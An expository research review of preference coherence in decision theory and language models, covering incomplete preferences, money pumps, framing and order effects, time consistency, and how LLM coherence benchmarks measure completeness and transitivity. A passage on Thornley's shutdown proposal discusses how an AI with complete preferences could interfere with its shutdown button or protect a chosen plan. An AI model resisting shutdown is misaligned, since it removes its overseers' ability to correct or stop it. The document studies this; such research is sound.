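The contract does show that the veto rule misses a gain, but Petersen's approach can capture the same gain without adding preferences. If John and David adopted a joint plan before they knew which pizza they would get, they would reject "refuse every swap", because the plan in the last row gives both a higher average. Wentworth and Lorell have shown that short-sighted trading with gaps wastes opportunities, but not that an agent able to plan must close its gaps to use them.

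### Does the rule itself close the gaps?

An agent that has swapped A+ for B must refuse A from then on, as if it preferred B to A. After enough choices, such restrictions might add up to a complete ranking, a worry Petersen calls trammelling.

His answer relies on the difference between the plans an agent may choose and the plan it does choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which lie in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it could have picked either, and its later steps only carry out the choice.

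In the discussion of Petersen's work, Wentworth called this redefining the problem, because the rule "frontloads all the trammelling". The agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that picking B from a list of A, A+ and B doesn't reveal a preference for B over A+, because the agent might pick A+ if someone offered the same list again. Both have a point, since repeating the choice would still reveal the gap, but an observer who sees only one series of trades could explain them with a complete ranking.

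The disagreement matters because Thornley wants to design AI systems that people can shut down. He proposes that such a system should have gaps in its preferences between courses of events in which it is shut down at different times. A system with complete preferences would prefer some of these to others and have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Wentworth fears that a system following Petersen's rule would choose a plan at the start, either one in which someone presses the button or one in which nobody does, and then protect that plan. Petersen answers that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this, but he hasn't yet worked out how an agent that meets all of them would behave.

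Petersen also has formal results for agents that meet options they hadn't imagined. If the series turns out longer than expected but contains no new outcomes, the agent can still choose among all the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. If new outcomes appear, some gaps may close in practice. But if the agent's preferences are transitive, it can still choose among outcomes that it can't compare and that are not worse than any other outcome.

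To measure how much freedom remains, he sorts the outcomes into classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes. If every version of the egg is in one class and every version of the album in another, the agent always stays free to choose between the best egg and the best album. Many everyday preference gaps can't be sorted this way. An agent with no preference between the egg and the album would probably prefer the egg and a million dollars to either, so that third option would belong to both classes. In such cases the count of free choices doesn't apply, but the result for outcomes that nothing beats still does.

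An agent that is safe from every money pump may still let its preferences change, because it may have little reason to keep its gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y will usually resist a change that reverses this, because it would later choose Y. But if an agent has a gap between X and Y and someone turns it into a preference for X, the agent will later choose X, which it doesn't mind now. Thornley calls this a serious limitation of his proposal.

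### What gaps cost when outcomes are uncertain

Incomplete preferences also cause conflicts that don't involve traders. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Harvey Lederman describes someone who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She would like one more of each. She has no preference between keeping her current fruit and giving up two oranges for four apples, or between keeping it and giving up two apples for four oranges. A coin toss would decide which of the two trades she makes.

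On average she gains one apple and one orange, which seems a good reason to want the toss. But the toss will leave her with only one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has. This second point relies on a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance: if someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

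With complete preferences, Negative Dominance follows from a rule that almost nobody disputes: if every outcome of one gamble is at least as good as every outcome of another, the first gamble is at least as good as the second. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options and some other plausible assumptions hold. Most existing theories of incomplete preferences keep independence. In these theories, the agent has several utility functions and prefers one gamble to another if its average utility is higher on all of them, as John and David do with their contract. Lederman instead keeps Negative Dominance, weakens independence, and proves that the resulting theory is consistent.

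The gambler broke independence and was exploitable because its preference reversed partway through the series, so it foresaw that it would act against its earlier wishes. Weakening independence does not necessarily create this problem. If a preference only turns into a gap, the agent can decline the later offer without acting against any preference.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation to a coin toss between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the $160,000 job, even if she doesn't prefer it to either job in the toss. In their view, Negative Dominance makes her care about overall rankings as such, when she should care about the money and the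 vacation.

Their main target is a different principle, Statewise Maximality. Consider two gambles on a coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of preferred outcomes, so the agent must prefer the sweetened gamble. But the agent has no preference between A and B+ if the coin lands heads, or between B and A+ if it lands tails. Statewise Maximality therefore allows it to have no preference between the gambles. This conflict is separate from Lederman's. Negative Dominance permits a preference for the sweetened gamble because A+ is better than A, and Lederman shows that Negative Dominance is compatible with stochastic dominance.

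Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance by showing that the agent should not mind which side of the coin brings A and which brings B. They let A be an apple and B an orange, add poison as a third outcome, and assume that an agent doesn't mind which side brings the fruit and which the poison. In the next four gambles, each event again has a probability of one third:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
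|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only in which event gives the poison and which gives one of the fruits, so the agent is indifferent between neighbours. By transitivity, it is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These have the same outcome under event 3, and the Sure-Thing Principle lets the agent ignore any event under which two gambles have the same outcome. The two gambles then differ only in that the apple and the orange have changed places. The plain gamble is therefore exactly as good as one with B on heads and A on tails, and the sweetened gamble is better than that one whichever way the coin lands.

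The argument won't convince anyone who rejects the Sure-Thing Principle, which is closely related to independence. Bales, Cohen and Handfield are among its opponents. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, they argue for revising decision theory because incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life. A third response is to give up preference gaps. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman asks whether a puzzle of this kind shows that rational preferences must be complete, and Francis and Gustafsson themselves think it far from clear that gaps are rationally permissible.

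## How can preferences be stable over time and still depend on wording?

Petersen's results don't cover traders who reword an offer or wait for the agent's ranking to change. Rewording and waiting exploit different weaknesses, because an agent can give the same answer to the same words every day for a year and still give the opposite answer when someone describes the same options differently. Repeating a question in the same words therefore can't show whether the answer depends on the wording.

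### Kinds of invariance and stability

A tester who compares two answers has changed either the question or the occasion.

| What changes | Example | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "200 people will be saved" becomes "400 people will die" | invariance |
| Order or labels | The sure option moves from first place to second, or from "A" to "X" | invariance |
| Method of asking | The tester asks for a general principle, and then for a choice in a particular case | invariance |
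| Sample | The same prompt goes to the same model again | stability |
| Date | The same prompt goes to the same model a month later | stability |
| Model version | The same prompt goes to the model's successor | stability |

A person has new experiences over a month, but a language model that its developer hasn't updated does not. Asking the model the same question a month later therefore only draws another sample from the same distribution, unless the prompt mentions the date or the surrounding software has changed.

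Suppose a tester offers two models a sure option and a gamble with the same average outcome. Each model answers 100 times under gain wording and 100 times under loss wording, and the tester gets the same results on a second day.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure option under gain wording | 100% | 60% |
| Takes the sure option under loss wording | 0% | 60% |
| Two answers to the same wording agree | 100% | 52% |
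| Two answers to different wordings agree | 0% | 52% |

X is perfectly stable but fails invariance as badly as a model can. Y satisfies invariance in its average choices, but it picks the sure option with probability 0.6 and the gamble with probability 0.4, so two of its answers agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

If a tester asked Y once under each wording, the two answers would differ 48% of the time, and the tester might wrongly attribute this to the wording. The tester can avoid this mistake by subtracting the rate of disagreement between repeats of one wording from the rate between the two wordings. That leaves 100 − 0 = 100 percentage points for X and 48 − 48 = 0 for Y.

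Y's choice probability is the same on both days, although its individual answers vary. This variation can be hidden by a model's "temperature" setting, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words. At temperature zero the model picks the most likely word, so if Y replied with a single letter, it would take the sure option every time and look perfectly stable.

### Framing effects in people

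In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first program.

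Each student answered only one version, so the experiment doesn't show any one person reversing. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording, since 72% − 22% = 50%.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. In a simple version, a gain of n lives has value √n and a loss of n lives has value −√n.

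| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 | sure option |
| Lives lost | −√400 = −20 | −⅔ × √600 = −16.3 | gamble |

The wording moves the reference point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies". Within each wording, every option has a numerical value, so the ranking is complete and transitive, and a search for cycles would find none.

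In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman separate four main assumptions behind expected utility theory: cancellation (a relative of the independence axiom), transitivity, dominance and invariance. Dominance forbids choosing an option that is worse than another in some circumstances and better in none. Many theorists had given up cancellation to fit people's actual choices, and some had given up transitivity while keeping dominance and invariance. Invariance usually went unstated because theories described a gamble only by its payoffs and probabilities, which leaves out its wording.

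One of their 1981 experiments catches a failure of independence and a failure of invariance side by side. Three groups faced these choices, and one participant in ten played for real money:

| Question | Options | Share choosing the $30 |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| Two stages | The same options, but only after a 25% chance of getting that far. Participants choose beforehand | 74% |
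| Combined | A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45 | 42% |

The one-stage and combined questions offer different gambles, and the drop from 78% to 42% violates the independence axiom. The two-stage and combined questions offer the same gambles, since 25% of 80% is 20%, so the drop from 74% to 42% violates invariance.

In a study of lung cancer treatments, the share of people preferring radiation to surgery rose from 18% to 44% when the researchers gave death rates instead of survival rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger, which found a reliable framing effect across many studies, though its size depended on task design.

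### Framing effects in language models

The same paper warns that famous problems such as the disease question may appear in a language model's training data, so a model might repeat the published human result or the textbook comment on it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives some support for this concern. A decision model called Jev made almost invariant choices, taking the sure option in all 500 answers under gain wording and in 485 of 500 under loss wording. But the probability it assigned to the risky option was 34 points higher on average under loss wording. When the researchers edited the scenario, loss wording instead lowered that probability by about 11 points. A tester who recorded only choices in the original scenario would have seen a small wording effect and missed the reversal.

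New scenarios avoid the problem of memory. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 of them about decisions in health, money, careers and legal claims, such as whether to adopt a treatment. The scenarios put the chance of success at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, stated either directly ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or through its complement ("40% chance of not achieving the favorable outcome"). Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

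The answer changed with the framing in 32.4% of the matched cases, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no", so counting only full reversals would have made these models look nearly invariant. In 98% of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain", and the most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording.

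To separate framing from ordinary variation, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the models on 32 more conversationally worded scenarios, sending every prompt three times. This gave three answers under gain wording and three under loss wording for each scenario at each probability. They compared the answers within each wording, and compared each gain answer with each loss answer. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, and answers to different wordings 34.3% of the time. Framing explains the difference of 27 percentage points, by the same subtraction that gave X a score of 100 and Y a score of zero. The 7.1% is notable because the researchers had set the temperature to zero.

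They also tried two remedies on the conversational prompts:

| Prompt | Answer changed between framings |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% |
| Instruction to work out both probabilities and rely on them | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities written into the prompt | 6.7% |

Writing both probabilities into the prompt is close to what Tversky and Kahneman (1986) called a canonical representation, a standard form into which a decision maker would translate every version of a problem before judging it. They argued that people don't translate problems this way on their own, and these models evidently don't either. The remedy works partly by making the two prompts more alike, so it doesn't show whether the models have become less sensitive to wording.

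One defence of the models is that a person who stresses the chance of failure in conversation often has a reason to, so the framing may carry information that a careful adviser should use. That defence is weaker here, because two annotators checked that every pair kept the same facts and added no further hint of severity. Zhang and colleagues also point out that advice can be consistent and still bad, and most of their scenarios have no agreed right answer.

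### The order of the options

Swapping the order of two options is a cleaner test than rewording them. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also gave a deadline by which the money had to serve its purpose. The researchers varied the order, the labels, the size of the later sum and the surrounding story. The table gives the share of matched prompts that got the same answer in both orders.

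| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 6 months | 73% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

With a two-year deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose whichever option came first in every pair. Chance can't explain this, since a model choosing at random would pick the same option in both orders for about half of the pairs. In the pooled data, it chose each option 50% of the time, so it looked undecided. With deadlines of six months and ten years, its choice didn't depend on order.

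Other models showed order effects under different conditions and in the opposite direction. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum 100% of the time when it was listed second and 23% when it was listed first. Invariance to order is also separate from invariance to labels. Replacing "a" and "b" with "x" and "y" had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, although reversing the order of the options could completely reverse its answers.

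Two columns of the table also bear on stability across versions, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later release of Qwen3-4B. With no deadline, both models chose the later sum more than 95% of the time. With a two-year deadline, which is too soon for the later sum to arrive, the older model still chose it 82% of the time and the newer one 50%. Testing only the question without a deadline would have missed this difference.

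### Principles, choices and writing tasks

A tester can also change the method of asking. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) first asked models whether they accepted a general principle, in ten paraphrases, and then gave them concrete choices that the principle seemed to settle. They measured the gap between how often a model endorsed the principle and how often it followed it. A model that endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the concrete cases scores 0.4. Averaged over 23 principles, GPT-4.1 scored 0.37 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.36.

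Part of this gap exists because the general and concrete questions asked about different things, which is not a failure of invariance. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of the concrete cases had a car swerve into two people to spare five. Someone can say yes to one and no to the other without contradiction. Another question asked for a belief about whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the concrete case told the model to play the role of "Peter" and choose a partner.

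In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the choice fixed and changed the task around it. Models chose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has cooler people and which has the higher life expectancy. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers also varied the paraphrase and the temperature, and counted how often a change produced a statistically significant difference in the answers.

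| What changed | Significant differences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 tests | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 tests | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 tests | 5% |

With the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of tests come out positive by chance. Temperature therefore had no detectable effect, and the effect of paraphrase is hard to distinguish from chance with only 30 tests, but the writing task had a clear effect.

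In another experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes like those used by Mazeika and colleagues, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to AI systems. Rankings under different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Both figures can be true because the broad order hardly changes (saving a life ranks above receiving money, which ranks above owing it), while nearby outcomes change places, moving 2.5 positions out of 50 on average.

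A model's preferences can change a great deal with the task it is doing. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also varied across the five tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

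The answer depends on whether a writing task changes the options being compared. A model that picks a country for a video script may be judging which one suits the script, as a ghostwriter would, and its own ranking may not have changed. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preference from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. They argue that their conclusion holds either way, because a developer who tests a model with bare questions learns little about what it will choose inside a task. They also found that the bare question's results were often among the furthest from the rest, so it was not a neutral midpoint.

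### Asking again at a later date

"Do you want $100 today or $110 in a week?" is an odd question to repeat. Four weeks later the words are the same, but they refer to different payments. The tester could instead name calendar dates, which keeps the payments the same and makes them four weeks closer. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, showed that these are tests of different properties. His experiment measured, for each student, the smallest later payment that would persuade the student to wait a week beyond an earlier payment of $100. He measured it three times:

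- a, when asked now about $100 today
- b, when asked now about $100 in four weeks
- c, when asked in four weeks about $100 on that day

| Property | Requires | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | a = b | Moving both payments further off doesn't change the ranking |
| Time invariance | a = c | The same words get the same answer at a later date |
| Time consistency | b = c | The same payments get the same ranking at a later date |

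Any one of these three properties can hold without the other two. But any two together imply the third, because the same is true of the equations a = b, b = c and a = c. Halevy's proof applies this reasoning to every possible pair of payments and dates. So of the eight conceivable patterns of passing and failing, the three with exactly one failure are impossible. For completeness, transitivity, invariance, stability and exploitability, by contrast, all 32 patterns can occur.

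Because of this dependence, a tester who measures two of the three properties can sometimes infer the third. If one holds and the other fails, the third must fail. If both fail, the third may hold or fail.

Halevy's subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, some of whom received the $100 or the larger sum they had chosen. The 117 in his main experiment covered all five possible patterns:

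| Properties that held | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) |
| Only stationarity | 25 (21%) |
| Only time consistency | 15 (13%) |
| Only time invariance | 12 (10%) |
| None | 24 (21%) |

An experiment on a single day can measure only stationarity. It would have classified 25 students as consistent because their answers were stationary, although they later changed their minds, and 15 as inconsistent, although they kept to their plans. Halevy suggests that a shortage of cash explains part of the change. Of 25 students who took the immediate $100 at every price on at least one of the two dates, only four gave the same answers on both.

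Some of these properties are also more reasonable to demand than others. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds no intuitive appeal in stationarity. He describes a person whose preferences about drinking wine on particular days violate it, although she never disagrees with her future self about any of those days. Millner (2018) notes that time invariance and time consistency are equivalent for individuals who discount the future in the standard way. This follows from Halevy's result, because standard discounting is stationary. The equivalence doesn't hold for groups, which can choose consistently over time without time invariance.

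Among the five criteria, stability of preferences over dated payments means time consistency. A researcher who gives a language model a prompt about "today" and repeats it word for word a month later is testing time invariance instead, and would need Halevy's result and a second measurement to learn anything about time consistency.

### Trading with an agent whose ranking changes

A trader can profit from preferences that change over time or with wording. Suppose an investor has $600 in a failing fund. She can take $200 for certain or stay in for a one-third chance of getting all $600 back, and she values gains and losses by the square root of their size. She starts with the sure $200, and the trader charges $10 a swap.

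1. The trader describes losses: a certain loss of $400, or a two-thirds chance of losing $600. She pays $10 for the gamble.
2. The trader describes gains: a one-third chance of saving $600, or $200 saved for certain. She pays $10 to go back.

She has her sure $200 again and is $20 poorer. By the same rule, she would have paid up to about $68 for the first swap and $133 for the second, so the trader could have charged more. Her ranking was complete and transitive at both steps.

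A trader can exploit preferences that change over time without changing how any offer is worded. Suppose a student will receive $100 in week 4. Today she would wait until week 5 for $105, but when week 4 comes she will want at least $110 to wait. The trader offers to replace the $100 with $107 in week 5 for a $1 fee, and she accepts. In week 4 the trader offers her $100 immediately in place of the $107, for another $1, and she accepts again. She ends up with the $100 she would have received anyway, minus $2 in fees.

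In both cases the rule about past holdings, which forbids returning to something at a loss, would stop the second trade. But the agent can apply the rule only if it recognises what it is offered. The investor's record must show that "$200 saved" and "$400 lost" are the same position, and the student's must show that "$100 today" is what was earlier "$100 in week 4". Their preferences can still depend on wording or date, as long as their records identify options independently of both.

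The record must also cover everything the agent holds. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

| Decision | Sure option | Gamble | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | win $240 | 25% chance to win $1,000 | sure option (84%) |
| Losses | lose $750 | 75% chance to lose $1,000 | gamble (87%) |

The pair that 73% chose gives a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so it is $10 better either way. When 86 other people saw the combined figures, all of them chose the better pair.

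Someone who starts with the better pair and has the majority's preferences would accept two free swaps, one for each decision, and end up with the same chances and $10 less. Neither swap looks like a return to an old position when she considers it alone. To notice the loss, she would have to add up her holdings after each offer and compare the total with what she had at the start.

The rule also forbids some trades in which nobody is exploited. For example, someone might sell a winter coat for $50 in April and want to buy it back for $60 in November. The rule forbids the purchase because she would return to an old holding with less money. She could count a coat in November as a different thing from a coat in April. But the student could also count $100 today and $100 in week 4 as different things, and the rule would then no longer protect her from the trader.

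## What do coherence tests of language models measure?

To test a language model for coherence, researchers have to turn each criterion into something they can count. They have done this in different ways, so two studies that both report on "completeness" may have measured different properties.

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models forced choices between outcomes. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models questions about money and ethics and let them answer "Indifferent". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a test in which 12 models chose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose a task and then start working on it.

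The table lists the name of each criterion next to the property the test measures. Decisiveness here means how far a model's choice probabilities are from 50%.

| Study | Name of criterion | What the researchers count | Property measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Completeness | Average confidence, with both orders pooled | Decisiveness |
| | Transitivity | Cycles in random groups of three outcomes | Transitivity and decisiveness |
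| Tak and colleagues | Completeness | Questions that get the same choice in both orders | Invariance to order |
| | Transitivity | Groups of three without a cycle | Transitivity |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | Completeness | Probability of replying with an offered letter | Keeping to the answer format |
| | Reflexivity | How evenly the model chooses between two identical options | Invariance to position and label |
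| | Transitivity | Chains of two choices that the third choice confirms, with position bias removed | Transitivity |
| | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Change in the odds between two options when a worse third option joins them | Invariance to the menu |
| Wang and colleagues | Coherence | Cycles in single answers, with the order random | Transitivity, decisiveness and position bias |

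### Three measures of completeness

Average confidence is high when a model nearly always picks the same option from a pair, whichever is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues found that it rises with a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and read this as a sign of growing completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between the options in many pairs has complete preferences and would have low average confidence. The average also depends on the list of outcomes, since a choice between $10 and $500,000 is easier than one between a kayak and a horse.

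A high score doesn't guarantee an orderly ranking either. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive answers might be "merely random arrangements". If a model chose between each pair of options by coin toss and always repeated that choice, its confidence would be 100%, but about a quarter of all groups of three options would form cycles. The largest models formed cycles less than 1% of the time, which rules out such an arrangement for them.

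Tak and colleagues ask each question twice with the options swapped, for example $100 today against $105 tomorrow. A model passes if it picks the same option both times, and fails if its choice depends on the order or if it calls the options incomparable. A choice that depends on the order violates invariance, which can happen even when an agent has complete preferences. Calling the options incomparable is closer to a failure of completeness, because the model has declined to rank them. The test combines both kinds of failure in one score. It is also unclear how the rule treats a model that answers "Indifferent" both times, although completeness allows indifference.

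The portfolio study measures completeness as the probability that the model's next word is one of the letters on offer. Eleven of the 12 models scored above 0.9, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758. Some models tend to start a reply with a formatting mark such as an asterisk, which would lower this score without affecting how the model ranks the portfolios.

None of the three measures can detect a preferential gap, because none of the tests offers a slightly improved version of an option.

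### Cycles and chance

The transitivity tests are closer to the definition, but their scores aren't comparable because guessing earns a different score on each. A model that answered by coin toss would form a cycle in 25% of groups of three, so it would pass Tak and colleagues' test 75% of the time. The portfolio study counts a group only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and then checks whether the third choice agrees. A coin toss would agree half the time and score 0.5.

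Most models scored well above that. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score in its text, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku's third choice therefore contradicted its first two in about one case in seven. The researchers could read exact probabilities from the seven open models, but they estimated Haiku's from repeated answers, so sampling error may have produced some of those contradictions.

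In a broader check, Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstone model to some of a language model's choices and test how often it predicts the favoured option in the rest. Its predictions are more accurate for language models with higher MMLU scores. As in the restaurant example, choices that fit a Thurstone model can still violate strong stochastic transitivity.

Some tests of the other axioms measure how well a model follows instructions more than what it prefers. Tak and colleagues test independence with choices such as a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Their prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a model with no preferences of its own could pass by following the instruction and doing the arithmetic. They leave this instruction out of some questions on completeness and transitivity.

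### Tests of invariance

Textbooks define reflexivity as the requirement that every option rank at least as high as itself. The portfolio study turns this into an experiment by offering the same portfolio twice, once as A and once as B. The score is

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two letters. A model that replies "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% of the time scores 0.4. The table gives the results for five of the 12 models. All 12 scored a perfect 1.000 on monotonicity, which requires a model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.

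| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |

GPT-4o almost always picks the same option letter when the portfolios are identical, yet its ranking of different portfolios contains no cycles. The researchers argue that its low reflexivity has no economic consequence, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. That is true of identical portfolios, but position could still decide which of two nearly identical portfolios the investor gets.

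The reflexivity score also depends on how randomly the model answers. Suppose a model's preference for the letter A leads it to pick A 88% of the time, which gives a score of 0.24. At twice the temperature, with the same preference for the letter, it would pick A 73% of the time and score 0.54. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest reflexivity of the 12 models, and its choices respond to a portfolio's expected return about 40 times more weakly than Gemma 4's do. Part of its high score may come from responding weakly to everything, including position.

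The last column has a similar weakness. It compares the odds of choosing one portfolio over another before and after the tester adds a third that is worse than both. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. If the odds fell from 99:1 to about 6.6:1, the model would still pick the same portfolio 87% of the time. So such a score shows that the strength of a preference depends on the menu, but not that the preference reverses.

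Mazeika and colleagues tested invariance separately from their completeness and transitivity scores. They translated the questions into six languages besides English, rephrased them, changed their punctuation and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. They show results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

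A strong correlation shows that the broad ranking stays the same, but nearby outcomes can still swap ranks, as they did when Trhlik and colleagues varied the writing task. Mazeika and colleagues compare the correlations with those of random utilities, which are easy to beat. The checks also cover only two models from one developer, so they don't show whether invariance improves with scale as the other scores do.

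### A model that always picks the first option

A model that always picks the first option has no preference between the options themselves. Its result depends entirely on how the tester arranges the questions.

| How the tester asks | What the tester records | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order: A or B, B or C, A or C | A over B, B over C, A over C, every time | Decisive and transitive |
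| Fixed order: A or B, B or C, C or A | A over B, B over C, C over A, every time | Decisive and cyclic |
| Both orders equally often, answers pooled | 50% for every option | Indifferent |
| Both orders, answers compared | A different option each time | Incomplete, by Tak and colleagues' rule |
| Identical options | The first letter every time | Complete but not reflexive, by the portfolio study's scores |
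| Random order, one answer per pair | A cycle in a quarter of groups of three | Often cyclic |

In the last row, the random order gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of coming first and winning, so cycles are as common as with coin flips. This design therefore can't distinguish a model that always picks the first option from an indifferent one that tosses a coin for each answer. Asking every pair in both orders would distinguish them, because the first-option model changes its choice every time and the coin tosser changes it half the time.

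One model can also pass one test and fail another in the same battery. Tak and colleagues give three sample transitivity questions about telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent, and telling the truth. The lie comes first in both questions that include it, and silence comes before the truth. A model that always picks the first option would therefore rank the lie above silence and the truth, and silence above the truth, which is transitive. But it would fail every question on completeness.

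Cycle counts based on pooled answers depend on how the tester converts scores into preferences. If the tester turns the 50% scores directly into a preference relation, the model counts as indifferent between all options and has no cycles. If the tester instead draws a winner for each pair at random from those scores, an average of 25% of the sets of three options form cycles.

Position bias has misled researchers. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and the same bet on an urn with an unknown mix. Most models strongly preferred the known urn. The version of Olmo3-7B that doesn't reason before answering appeared neutral because it largely followed the order of the options, which the researchers had randomised.

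Mazeika and colleagues found that when preferences were weak, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". They interpret this position bias as indifference because averaging over both orders of the options improved the fit. But averaging would also improve the fit if the bias were an error that distorts close choices. The better fit therefore justifies averaging, but doesn't show whether the bias reflects indifference or error.

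### Does coherence rise with capability?

Most preference tests only ask a model what it would choose. Wang and colleagues object that people's stated and actual choices often differ, so they made each model act on its choice. In one experiment, the model picked one of two questions and then answered it. The questions came from a set of 180 real ones from Quora and 20 synthetic ones. In another, the model picked one of two work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and began the work. To save money, the researchers cut off the work tasks after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but they didn't tell the models this before they chose.

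Nearly all the models preferred the synthetic questions, which the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models write when free to write anything. They tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

Wang and colleagues measured coherence by counting cycles. Each model compared every pair of question categories 20 times, with different questions each time, for 900 choices in all. The models saw each pair of questions once, with the two options in random order, so a model that always picked the first option would form cycles in about 600 of the 2,400 groups of three.

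On the questions, more capable models had lower cycle rates, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. These models scored between 12 and 57 on it. Six other measures of capability or recency gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 on the questions and between −0.41 and −0.63 on the work tasks.

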